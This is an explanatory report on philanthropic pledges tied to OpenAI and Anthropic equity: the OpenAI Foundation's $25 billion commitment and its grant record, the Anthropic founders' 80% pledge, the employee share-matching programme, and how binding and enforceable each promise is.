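# Charitable and equity pledges by frontier AI developers: what they promise, what binds them and who controls the spending

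## The pledges and the organisations behind them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since October 2025 both companies, or people and organisations that hold shares in them, have promised large sums for charitable and public purposes. The first big promises were a $25 billion commitment by the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Almost all of this money would have to come from shares in the two companies, so the value of the promises changes with share prices.

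A nonprofit is an organisation with no owners. It may earn money and own a business, but it must use its assets for its stated purpose, and nobody can take its surplus as profit. A nonprofit that controls a company is that company's nonprofit parent. Equity is ownership in a company, usually split into shares. Shareholders get part of any dividends and can generally sell their shares, and most shares also carry a vote on who sits on the board. Voting rights and financial rights can be held separately, as they mostly are at OpenAI and Anthropic.

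A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, lists a third consideration for directors to balance, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Unlike a charity, a public benefit corporation can pay dividends, and its legal form does not oblige it to give money away.

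A recapitalization replaces one set of ownership claims on a company with another, and need not bring in new money. OpenAI's recapitalization is the reorganisation it completed on 28 October 2025.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was, and on paper still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and products on a larger scale. Investors in the subsidiary accepted a cap on their returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary from the start.

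The nonprofit then shrank as a charity. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to public tax filings cited in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report published by WTOP. Much of the drop presumably came from moving research into the subsidiary. In 2024 the nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants but took in only $4,433 in gifts. Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, cautioned in the same report that tax forms give a poor picture of OpenAI, because whether its products serve humanity matters as much as what it spends on charity.

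In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the arrangement by turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and having the nonprofit give up control of it in return for shares. Former employees and charities objected, as did Elon Musk, an early donor who was already suing the company. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Negotiations over the details continued until October.

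The recapitalization gave OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, a defined stake in the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. At closing the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued that stake at approximately $130 billion in the announcement *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft, an early investor, held roughly 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Either valuation implies that OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion.

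The Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares, but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. It also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will get these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that threshold at that point, the more shares it will get.

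These holdings have already grown on paper. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values them at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares (presumably the warrant) at the end of 2025. That total would make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

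OpenAI announced the $25 billion commitment and the recapitalization together. Critics argued that the new structure would send profits meant for a charitable purpose to investors, founders and employees. In a separate article that day, Fortune (2025) presented the promise of large grants as one of OpenAI's attempts to dampen such objections. The commitment equals a little under a fifth of the value of the Foundation's stake in October 2025.

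### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation too, but it has no nonprofit parent, so no charity started out with a claim on its shares.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust resembles the foundation only in its power over the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the company's final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors. It does so through special shares that carry no economic rights, so they give it no money to donate. The co-founders jointly hold a single share, also without economic rights, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and in practice lets them decide the other three seats. Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%, hold shares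 without a vote on general matters.

Charitable money at Anthropic therefore had to come from people who owned shares. In January 2026, all seven co-founders were pledging to donate 80% of their wealth, according to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). Other employees had promised shares, and the company said it would match their contributions.

In October 2026 Anthropic itself also made a pledge, committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). On 20 November it announced that it had closed its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The pledged shares now have a daily market price, which OpenAI's shares still lack.

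### The main pledges

| Made public | Who promised | Amount | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no deadline | The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their wealth, later restated as 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic: about $79 billion at the last private share price, $112 billion at the IPO price | Their own shares |
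| January 2026 | Anthropic employees, with a company match | No overall dollar figure | Employees' shares and the company's match |
| March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion over the following year | The Foundation's resources, chiefly its stake in OpenAI Group |
| 18 October 2026 | Anthropic | 5% of its shares: about $50 billion at the last private share price, about $70 billion at the IPO price | The company's own shares |

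Adding up the amounts would be a mistake, because the Foundation's $1 billion is for causes similar to those of the $25 billion and may well be the first part of it.

The founders pledged shares, so the value of their pledge rose with the share price even though nobody promised anything more. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted roughly 1.69 billion founders' shares in the October filing. At the price from the last private funding round, they were worth $99.3 billion, and 80% of that is $79.4 billion. Less than a month later, the shares went on sale at $83 and the same 80% came to $112 billion, a figure that Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, attributes to the Associated Press. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35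 billion.

Employees' pledges get less attention than the founders' but may be very large. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that about half of the company's employees take part in the matching programme. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that, according to Anthropic, the new fund (5%), the founders' pledge and the employee programme together come to roughly 20% of its shares. Faisal's figure of 846.8 million shares for the fund implies that the founders' part is about 8%. That leaves perhaps 7% for employees and the match, though this is a rough estimate because the 20% total is rounded. Even half of that 7% would be worth tens of billions of dollars at the IPO price.

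The table excludes some similar-sounding announcements. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, another Associated Press report, published by Boston 25 News. This is a policy proposal and doesn't commit OpenAI to paying anything. According to the same report, Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, has pledged to donate some shares of his own company without specifying an amount.

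### Four things that go by the name of commitment

Announcements use the word "commitment" for at least four different things, and anyone who runs them together will badly overrate some of these pledges.

The loosest kind of pledge is a statement of intent, in which the donor tells the public what it plans to do without making a commitment to any particular charity. OpenAI's $25 billion pledge is one, because Taylor named two broad areas of work but no recipients or timetable. The founders' pledge is another, since Anthropic's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable.

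A promise to a named recipient can be more binding. If a donor writes to a university promising $10 million for a laboratory, the university may hire staff or turn down other donors because of the letter. If the money never arrives, the university has lost something and may have a claim in court. None of the pledges in the table has a named recipient.

A grant is approved once the people with authority over the money have settled on a recipient and an amount. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced on 1 October 2026 that the foundation had selected 163 nonprofits to receive $50 million in total, about $300,000 each on average, from its People-First AI Fund for community organisations. These grants were approved, but the announcement does not show that any money had been paid by that date, because a funder can pay in instalments or attach conditions. Yearly grant totals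 can also include unpaid money, because under US accounting rules a funder records an unconditional grant when it makes the promise, which can be well before it pays.

A donor gives up money or shares only by completing a transfer to somebody else. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so shares moved into it remain under Anthropic's ownership. According to Boston 25 News, the company can claim a tax deduction only once shares go on to a public charity. Mittendorf told the Associated Press that he saw the move more as a plan for later than as a present act, which seems right given the fund's current structure.

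A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives assets to the account and recommends grants from it later. Sataua lists these funds among the routes the Anthropic founders might use. The gift is legally complete because the donor cannot take it back, but a hospital or research group may still wait years to receive any of it.

The Foundation's grants in 2025 totalled about $41 million, according to EconoTimes, or roughly one six-hundredth of the $25 billion.

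### What an appraiser needs to ask

Anyone valuing one of these pledges can work through the following questions roughly in order, since there is little point in asking when a sum is due before knowing whether anyone owes it.

1. What exactly did the promisor say, and how much has it approved and paid so far?
2. Can anyone enforce the promise, whether a charity in court or a state attorney general?
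3. When does the money have to go out, if there is any deadline at all?
4. How do shares in an AI company become money that a charity can spend?
5. Who decides whether and how to spend it?
6. Can a foundation hold a company to account when nearly all its wealth is shares in that company?
7. What will the money pay for? "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for work that helps society withstand AI's risks, could cover a great deal, and alignment research (technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) may be a small part of it.
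8. What do the Foundation's early community grants, and the outside advice it took before making them, show about how it gives?
9. How have other billionaires' giving pledges turned out?
10. What wording would make a pledge binding, and how far do the present ones fall short of it?

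## What OpenAI's $25 billion commitment says and what has been spent

Taylor announced the $25 billion commitment on 28 October 2025 in one sentence: "The OpenAI Foundation will initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas." The announcement adds only a short paragraph on each area, so readers have to work out what the Foundation owes from those few lines.

### The original wording

The Foundation alone made the promise. Taylor did not commit OpenAI Group, which earns the revenue, to supply any of the money. He expected the Foundation to pay for its philanthropy out of its stake in the company, and pointed out that the stake would be worth more if the company did well.

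The Foundation's wording, "focusing on" a commitment, is weaker than a promise to grant $25 billion. If it had made that promise and then granted $10 billion, it would clearly have fallen short, but it is much harder to show that it has failed to focus on a commitment.

"Initially" could mean that the $25 billion is a first instalment. It could also mean that the Foundation will start with health and AI resilience and may move on to other causes before it has spent the $25 billion. The Foundation's later wording supports the first reading, but the sentence itself doesn't rule out the second.

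The commitment is fixed at $25 billion, unlike the Anthropic founders' percentage, so it doesn't change however much OpenAI's share price rises or falls. It also has no deadline, and inflation reduces what the money can buy the later it is paid. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion paid in 2050 would buy about as much as $480 million did in 2025.

Taylor described the two areas loosely. Under health, he mentioned open datasets and funding for scientists, but only as examples of how the work would start. Under resilience, he wrote that the Foundation would "devote resources" to practical technical solutions, which could mean grants, staff or projects that the Foundation runs itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Foundation planned to spend through "external grants and programs", which doesn't clarify what he meant.

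Taylor also left out several things that a lender or a building contractor would insist on:

- A deadline. The Associated Press report that WTOP published in March 2026 noted that the commitment came without a time frame.
- A split between the two areas. The Foundation could put $24 billion into medical research and $1 billion into resilience, or the reverse, and keep its word either way.
- Recipients. No university, hospital or research group can point to the text and claim a share.
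- A consequence for missing the target. The Foundation does not have to hand shares to another charity if it falls behind, or even publish its progress.
- A rule for what counts as spending. The Foundation could count a grant when it approves it or only when it pays it.

Some of these gaps were reasonable when the recapitalization closed in October 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee in 2024, and nobody could sensibly have chosen recipients for $25 billion by then. The missing deadline and split are harder to excuse, because a board can set both without staff.

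### How the wording changed

The first sum with a date attached came five months later, on 24 March 2026, when Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. The money would go to life sciences and curing diseases (the new name for the health programme), jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. "Expects" makes this a forecast, though the Associated Press reported it as a pledge. The Foundation itself later used the firmer word "commitment" for the $1 billion, in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

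The $1 billion is far easier to check than the $25 billion because it has a minimum amount and an end date. If "the next year" means the twelve months after Taylor wrote, the end date is 24 March 2027. Bloomberg Law took it to mean calendar 2026, which ends almost three months earlier, and so did Observer, which reported that the Foundation would invest the money "this year".

Reporters also disagreed about how the two sums fit together. In The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the whole $1 billion is an early slice of the $25 billion. Taylor claimed less. He wrote that the $1 billion "includes early investments toward" the larger commitment, which he described as one to curing diseases and AI resilience. So some of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion and some does not, and he gave no proportions. (The Next Web's article is shaky on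 the numbers elsewhere too. It gives $130 billion as the value of the whole for-profit company, when that was the value of the Foundation's stake.)

The next version is in a footnote to *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Zaremba on the plans of the Foundation's resilience programme, which he leads. He wrote that the Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the next year, and $25 billion in its resilience and life sciences programmes "in the years ahead". The essay seems to date from about 1 June 2026, the day on which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the programme, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026).

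Those last four words are the closest thing to a timetable for the $25 billion, and they could mean five years or fifty. The footnote is also weaker than Taylor's original statement. Taylor called the $25 billion a commitment, while Zaremba wrote that the Foundation "expects" to invest it. Zaremba also repeated "over the next year" more than two months after Taylor first used the phrase, which, read literally, could move the deadline for the $1 billion from March to June 2027. That was probably loose drafting, but it would be unwise to let the Foundation choose between the two dates afterwards. March is the fairer test because Taylor's promise came first.

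The OpenAI Foundation also states on its home page that it "made an initial $25 billion commitment across two programs". The page is undated, but it uses the health programme's newer name, so the wording is later than Taylor's announcement. Here "initial" describes the commitment rather than the focus, which supports reading the $25 billion as a first instalment. The page lists the People-First AI Fund separately, at $50 million. The Foundation can change the page without notice, so anyone relying on the figure should keep dated copies.

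Taylor originally called the second area "technical solutions to AI resilience". By March the programme was called "AI resilience" and included research on how AI affects children. A broader programme makes the $25 billion easier to spend but leaves less of it for any one problem.

### Grants in 2024 and 2025

American charities report their grants each year on a public tax return, Form 990. OpenAI's form for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, records $7,610,333 in grants, up from $2,641,712 the year before. It lists 22 grants to 21 recipients. Fourteen of the grants, worth $4.9 million together, were for "superalignment" research, OpenAI's term for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The largest single grant was $1 million for an AI safety fund. Smaller grants included funding for school tutoring software and small-scale farming.

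The 2024 grant money almost certainly reached the recipients. OpenAI left blank the Form 990 balance-sheet line for grants promised but not yet paid, for both the start and the end of the year. The nonprofit's cash also fell from $20.7 million to $14.1 million, roughly as expected after paying out $7.6 million and earning $0.7 million.

In the same return's section on charitable accomplishments, OpenAI listed the free release of a language model, o1-mini, and early research on its video generator, Sora. Neither added to the grant total. If the Foundation ever reports progress towards the $25 billion in this way, the list of recipients and amounts will be a better guide to its spending than its description of its work.

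The Foundation's return for 2025 became public through a New York Times report of 1 December 2026. According to long extracts from the report on Slashdot, the return covers the Foundation's finances up to 31 December 2025, and the Foundation awarded about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025.

Nearly all of that was one batch of grants. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations through the People-First AI Fund. The number of recipients fits the return and the amounts match after rounding, so the $40.5 million and the $41 million are almost certainly the same money, and adding them would count it twice. If so, very little is left for anything else in 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit probably gave less to AI safety research in 2025 than in 2024, even though it became one of the richest charities in the world that year.

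It is less clear how much of the $41 million the Foundation had paid out by the end of 2025. It began the year with about $14 million on hand, a third of what it awarded, so either it received new money during the year or some community groups had not yet been paid by year-end. Both could easily be true, since it made the awards in December.

### Grants in 2026

The Foundation started 2026 with a small grants operation and then announced much larger sums. In April it announced its first $100 million of life sciences grants, according to Zaremba. In late May it launched a programme called Jobs and Economic Futures, for which his essay gives no amount. He also wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants. Blockchain.News reported that the Foundation had "launched" these grants, but on 1 June they were still only close to approval and the recipients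 had not been named.

The Foundation also continued its People-First AI Fund. In spring it announced a second wave of $9.5 million, which used up the fund's original $50 million. It committed another $50 million for 2026, with applications opening on 15 June. On 1 October, in *Supporting Communities*, it announced awards to 163 nonprofits that total the same amount. According to the Foundation's update on the fund, the new $50 million is part of the one-year $1 billion. It is unclear from the update whether the $9.5 million is too, but that is only about 1% of the total.

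On 14 October the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million initiative for organisations that help city governments use AI. The $50 million is a joint figure, so it should not all be credited to the OpenAI Foundation. It was also only a budget at launch, with applications for grants of $500,000 to $2 million open until 29 November.

By early December, the Foundation had approved a total of $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a news brief from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The same figures appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a longer Chinese story that draws on the New York Times.

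钛媒体 attributed the $1 billion to the new tax return, very likely by mistake, because the return covers 2025 and the eight months to early December 2026 began in early April 2026. 凤凰网 gave the figures without crediting them to the return. The $1 billion figure most likely came from a statement by the Foundation to the Times, which would make it the Foundation's own count.

The ledger below puts these items in order.

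| Date | Grants or programme | Amount | Stage | Towards the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 grants, mostly for AI safety research | $7.6 million | Paid | No, earlier than the commitment |
| 2025 | Over 200 organisations, nearly all through the People-First AI Fund | About $41 million | Approved, perhaps not all paid by year-end | Little or none |
| April 2026 | Life sciences | $100 million | Approved | Yes |
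| Spring 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second wave | $9.5 million | Approved | No |
| May 2026 | Jobs and Economic Futures | No amount in Zaremba's essay | Programme launched | Probably not |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Close to approval on 1 June | Yes |
| June to October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, new round | $50 million | Approved: applications from 15 June, awards announced in *Supporting Communities* on 1 October | No |
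| 14 October 2026 | Cities Deliver, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million from the two funders together | Open for applications until 29 November | Probably not |
| Early April to early December 2026 | The Foundation's total for the period | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | Overlaps with the 2026 rows above | In part |

The last row is a running total, so adding it to the rows above would count the same grants twice. The individual sums for 2026, excluding Cities Deliver, add up to about $290 million. The remaining roughly $700 million of the running total presumably went to the jobs programme and to grants from the second half of the year.

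The $1 billion may also include money not yet approved for named recipients. Both Chinese reports use a phrase that means "grant commitments", and a funder could count a program's budget under that phrase, such as the one for Cities Deliver, where applications had closed only days before.

If the $1 billion figure is sound and approving a grant counts as "investing", the Foundation reached its one-year target more than three months early. If only money already paid to recipients counts, it had not reached the target. "Several hundred million" could mean $300 million or $800 million. A gap between the amounts approved and paid is normal and would be worrying only if it stayed wide for several years.

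Outsiders will have to wait to check any of this. Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025, and the 2025 return appeared in December 2026. If that pattern holds, the 2026 return should appear in late 2027. The year covered by the promise runs into 2027, so its full official record may not be public until late 2028.

### How much counts towards the $25 billion

Only the life sciences and AI resilience programmes clearly count towards the $25 billion. Taylor and Zaremba both linked the money to those two programmes, and the same two appear on the home page. The community grants fall outside the commitment. Taylor wrote in his original announcement that it "builds on" the $50 million community fund, which most naturally means that the $25 billion is in addition to that fund.

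Jobs grants are better left out of the spending counted towards the $25 billion, because the Foundation attached that sum to two named programmes and its work on jobs isn't one of them. On a generous reading, a second footnote by Zaremba would allow them to be counted as resilience spending, since it described the economic effects of AI as part of the broader resilience agenda. But the footnote added that the Foundation was developing this work as a separate programme.

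On that basis, the approved grants that clearly count toward the $25 billion total about $230 million, or a little under 1%, assuming the June resilience grants went through. At most, about $950 million could count, or just under 4%. That is the whole $1 billion minus the new community round. The true figure is lower than $950 million by whatever the Foundation has approved for jobs and for cities, and the amount paid is lower still.

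Even if the Foundation approved $1 billion every year and all of it counted toward the commitment, it would take 25 years to reach $25 billion. The Foundation has only just built a grantmaking staff, so its first year is a poor guide to its later pace, but it has not promised to speed up.

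## What founders and employees have pledged from their shares

The OpenAI Foundation promised a fixed sum from one large stake. At Anthropic, the promises come from seven founders and about half of the company's 5,300 employees, who each decide what to do with their own shares. The founders have so far only stated an intention, but some employees have already given shares, and the company adds one or three more for each share they give.

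### The founders' 80%

The founders' pledge became widely known on 26 January 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. In one sentence, he wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth" and that Anthropic's staff had "individually pledged to donate company shares". He was arguing that rich people have an obligation to help with the inequality AI may cause. He cited the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, as proof that giving can save lives, but he didn't say that the founders' money would go to health or to any other cause.

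Nine months later, Anthropic restated the pledge in its registration statement, writing that each founder had pledged to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (quoted in Sataua). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) says the filing leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Whether or not a court would enforce the pledges, Anthropic plainly chose the words "voluntary" and "revocable" to discourage anyone from trying to enforce them.

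The change from "wealth" to "personal equity in Anthropic" could reduce how much a founder has pledged to give, because wealth includes cash from shares she has already sold and equity might not. Suppose a founder sells half of her shares, keeps the cash, and then gives away 80% of the remaining shares. She has given 80% of her equity at that moment, but only 40% of the shares she started with. Under the January wording, she would still owe 80% of the cash. The January wording is weak in other ways, because wealth shrinks when its owner spends it and nobody outside can measure it.

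Founders have been selling shares, though on a small scale as far as the figures show. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the sellers in an April 2026 share sale at $25.91 a share. Before the IPO, each founder planned to sell a little over 3.3 million more shares, or 1.4% of a typical founder's holding, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. Those shares were worth about $250 million at the middle of the expected price range. Neither version of the pledge makes clear whether 80% of the proceeds is going to charity.

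"Dedicate" is also looser than "donate". Sataua reports that the founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other philanthropic vehicles. If those other vehicles include a company the founder owns, the founder could dedicate shares without giving them up, much as Anthropic has done with its own Public Benefit Fund.

The founders do not appear to have published a signed text of the pledge, so outsiders have only Amodei's half-sentence and Anthropic's summary to go on. Two remarks hint at which causes might benefit, but both are expectations and neither gives an amount. In a May interview with the Associated Press, carried by Boston 25 News, Daniela Amodei said she expected Anthropic's success to lead to more support for disease research and for sharing prosperity around the world. After the IPO, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder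 would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

In a passage of his essay quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only the wealth. The founders vote jointly through Founder LLC, and Sataua reports that a founder can stay in it by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO. All seven could therefore give away 80% of those shares, or even 98%, without losing any of their control over general shareholder votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares that two charities already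 own, under two irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus.

### What 80% comes to

Fore reported that Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion when the essay came out. At that estimate, 80% of the seven founders' combined $25.9 billion would be $20.7 billion. The estimate was already out of date because it did not reflect talks that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, nearly double its previous valuation.

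The prospectus allows a better calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding on 30 September 2026. The holdings range from 241 million to 245 million shares and total 1.702 billion, 80% of which is 1.361 billion. The table below multiplies that 80% by the prices given by Protos and Canelakes, adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of September 2026.

| Date | Price per share | Where the price comes from | Value of the founders' 80% |
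|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $14.10 | Funding round | $19.2 billion |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | Funding round | $35.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | Funding round | $80.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $71.43 | Board's valuation, as worked out by Protos | $97.2 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | IPO price | $113.0 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | Close of first trading day | $132.3 billion |
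| 23 November 2026 | $87.64 | Market close | $119.3 billion |

The first row is close to Forbes' estimate of $20.7 billion, which suggests that Forbes used the September 2025 valuation. The totals for May and the IPO are slightly above the $79.4 billion and $112 billion in news reports because the Financial Express count includes some stock options (rights to buy shares at a set price). If the founders sold shares as planned at the IPO and the 80% pledge applies only to their remaining shares, the latest figure falls by about $1.6 billion.

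The pledge's value fell by $13 billion between the first close and 23 November, two trading days later, so a charity planning around it would do better to treat it as 1.36 billion shares than as a dollar amount.

At the latest price, the average founder would give away about $17.0 billion under an 80% pledge and keep $4.3 billion, which is more than Forbes thought each founder was worth in total in January. Fulfilling the pledge would therefore require little personal sacrifice by ordinary standards, which is a modest reason to expect the founders to do it.

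### How the employee match works

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, as they continue to work there. As early as 2022, it advertised a donation match to job applicants. Employees could pledge up to half of their equity grant, and Anthropic would donate three shares for each one they gave.

The terms later became less generous for new staff. According to Protos, the donation matching plan filed with the prospectus matches donated shares one-for-one for staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. Earlier recruits kept the three-for-one rate. The cap for newer staff is reportedly a quarter of their equity instead of half.

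Together, the two changes greatly reduce how much charity can receive. An early employee with 1,000 shares could give 500 and the company would add 1,500, for a total of 2,000, twice the employee's whole grant. If the reported cap is right, a later recruit with 1,000 shares can give 250 and the company will add 250, for a total of 500.

The match goes through these steps:

1. The employee pledges a portion of her equity. Nothing moves yet.
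2. Once shares have vested, and if the company's rules allow a transfer at that time, she gives some of them to a charity. The charity can be a donor-advised fund.
3. Anthropic works out the match, at one or three shares for each share given, and records its value as an expense. Before the IPO there was no market price, so the plan's administrator had to estimate a fair one in good faith.
4. Anthropic transfers the matching shares. These are Class N shares, which carry the same financial rights as ordinary ones but no vote. According to Anthropic, they generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity shouldn't have to accept a lower price for them.

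*Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, by Weinberg, describes the charity bill that Anthropic showed to prospective IPO investors as a non-cash expense. Shareholders still bear the expense, because each new share given to charity makes every existing share a slightly smaller part of the company.

At least one round of employee donations and company matching is complete. According to Protos, employees donated shares in August 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for the match, and it settled the match in October with about 28 million Class N shares. The number of shares employees gave has to be inferred. If Anthropic matched all of them three for one, employees gave about 9 million shares, and if it matched all of them one for one, they gave about 28 million. Together, employees and the company therefore transferred between about 37 million and 56 million shares, worth $2.7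 billion to $4 billion at the September valuation.

The gift from Anthropic's employees is the largest completed transfer behind any of the pledges at either company, though it has had far less attention than the founders' 80% pledge. It is at least two and a half times the $1 billion in grants that the OpenAI Foundation had approved by early December. That comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because the Foundation's total counts grants to other organisations, while much of the employees' gift is probably still in donor-advised funds. Anthropic was a private company in August, so its shares were hard to sell, and few food banks or research groups are set up to accept and hold such shares, though donor-advised funds often are.

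Employees have yet to give most of the shares they have pledged. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The 28 million shares from October equal about a twentieth of that. The size of the reserve suggests that employees did not put their pledged shares into donor-advised funds when they joined, although outsiders have sometimes assumed they did. Such transfers would make the pledges irreversible. TechCrunch warned that the final amount depends on whether employees carry out their commitments.

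TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company would add about $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share. Those figures imply about 240 million shares from employees and 560 million from the company, an average match of 2.3 to one. If that is right, early staff must account for most of the pledged shares. At the price on 23 November, the combined shares were worth about $70 billion, or about $26 million per participating employee, though the amount must differ enormously between someone who joined in 2021 and someone who joined last year.

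Those 800 million shares are about 4.7% of the company. Anthropic's statement that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good implied closer to 7% for employees and the match. Rounding or pledges made since September could explain much of the gap. The lower figure is safer to use because it is based on shares that Anthropic set aside.

The founders also work at Anthropic, but the company can't be planning to match their pledge in full, at least not from the reserve. Matching their 1.36 billion pledged shares one-for-one would take more than twice as many shares as the reserve holds. A three-for-one match would require more than 4 billion new shares, about a quarter of the company.

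TechCrunch's $156 billion total for Anthropic's charitable commitments combines the employees' pledges, the match and the company's Public Benefit Fund, but excludes the founders' pledges. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Canelakes, citing TechCrunch, gives as the IPO price. On that baseline, the first addition would become possible at about $124.50 a share. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* notes that these additions are at the board's discretion, so they don't belong in a total yet.

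### What happens inside a donor-advised fund

Donor-advised funds let people give now and choose recipients later, which suits many busy AI engineers. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. The public charity that holds an employee's account, known as the sponsor, legally owns any shares she contributes, and the gift stands even if she later loses her job or changes her mind about giving.

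The sponsor will normally sell the shares when it can and invest the proceeds as the donor prefers. The donor then recommends grants, for example $20,000 to a particular malaria charity. The sponsor checks that the recipient is eligible and makes the payment. The sponsor owns the money and can legally refuse, but sponsors rarely turn down a lawful request because donors would take their next gift elsewhere. Donors therefore keep most of the choice over where the money goes.

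Canelakes points out that no law requires an account to pay out anything in a given year. An employee could transfer shares in 2026 and recommend her first grant in 2046 without breaking any rule. The investments may grow in the meantime, allowing larger grants later, but that growth doesn't help a charity that needs staff this year.

Donors can set their own deadline for spending a pledge, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it promised $50 million to an account at the San Francisco Foundation. According to Canelakes, the money is for Bay Area nonprofits up to the end of 2027. A food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a local charity, shared the first $500,000, so 1% of the pledge had reached working charities within weeks. The public can check the rest against the end date, but has nothing comparable for the employees' accounts.

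Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told the Associated Press that he expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they can see how quickly the technology is changing things. His company depends on people opening these accounts, so he is hardly a neutral forecaster, but the August donations are some evidence for his view. The counterargument is that choosing good recipients for $10 million takes time, and people at a fast-growing AI company have very little of it.

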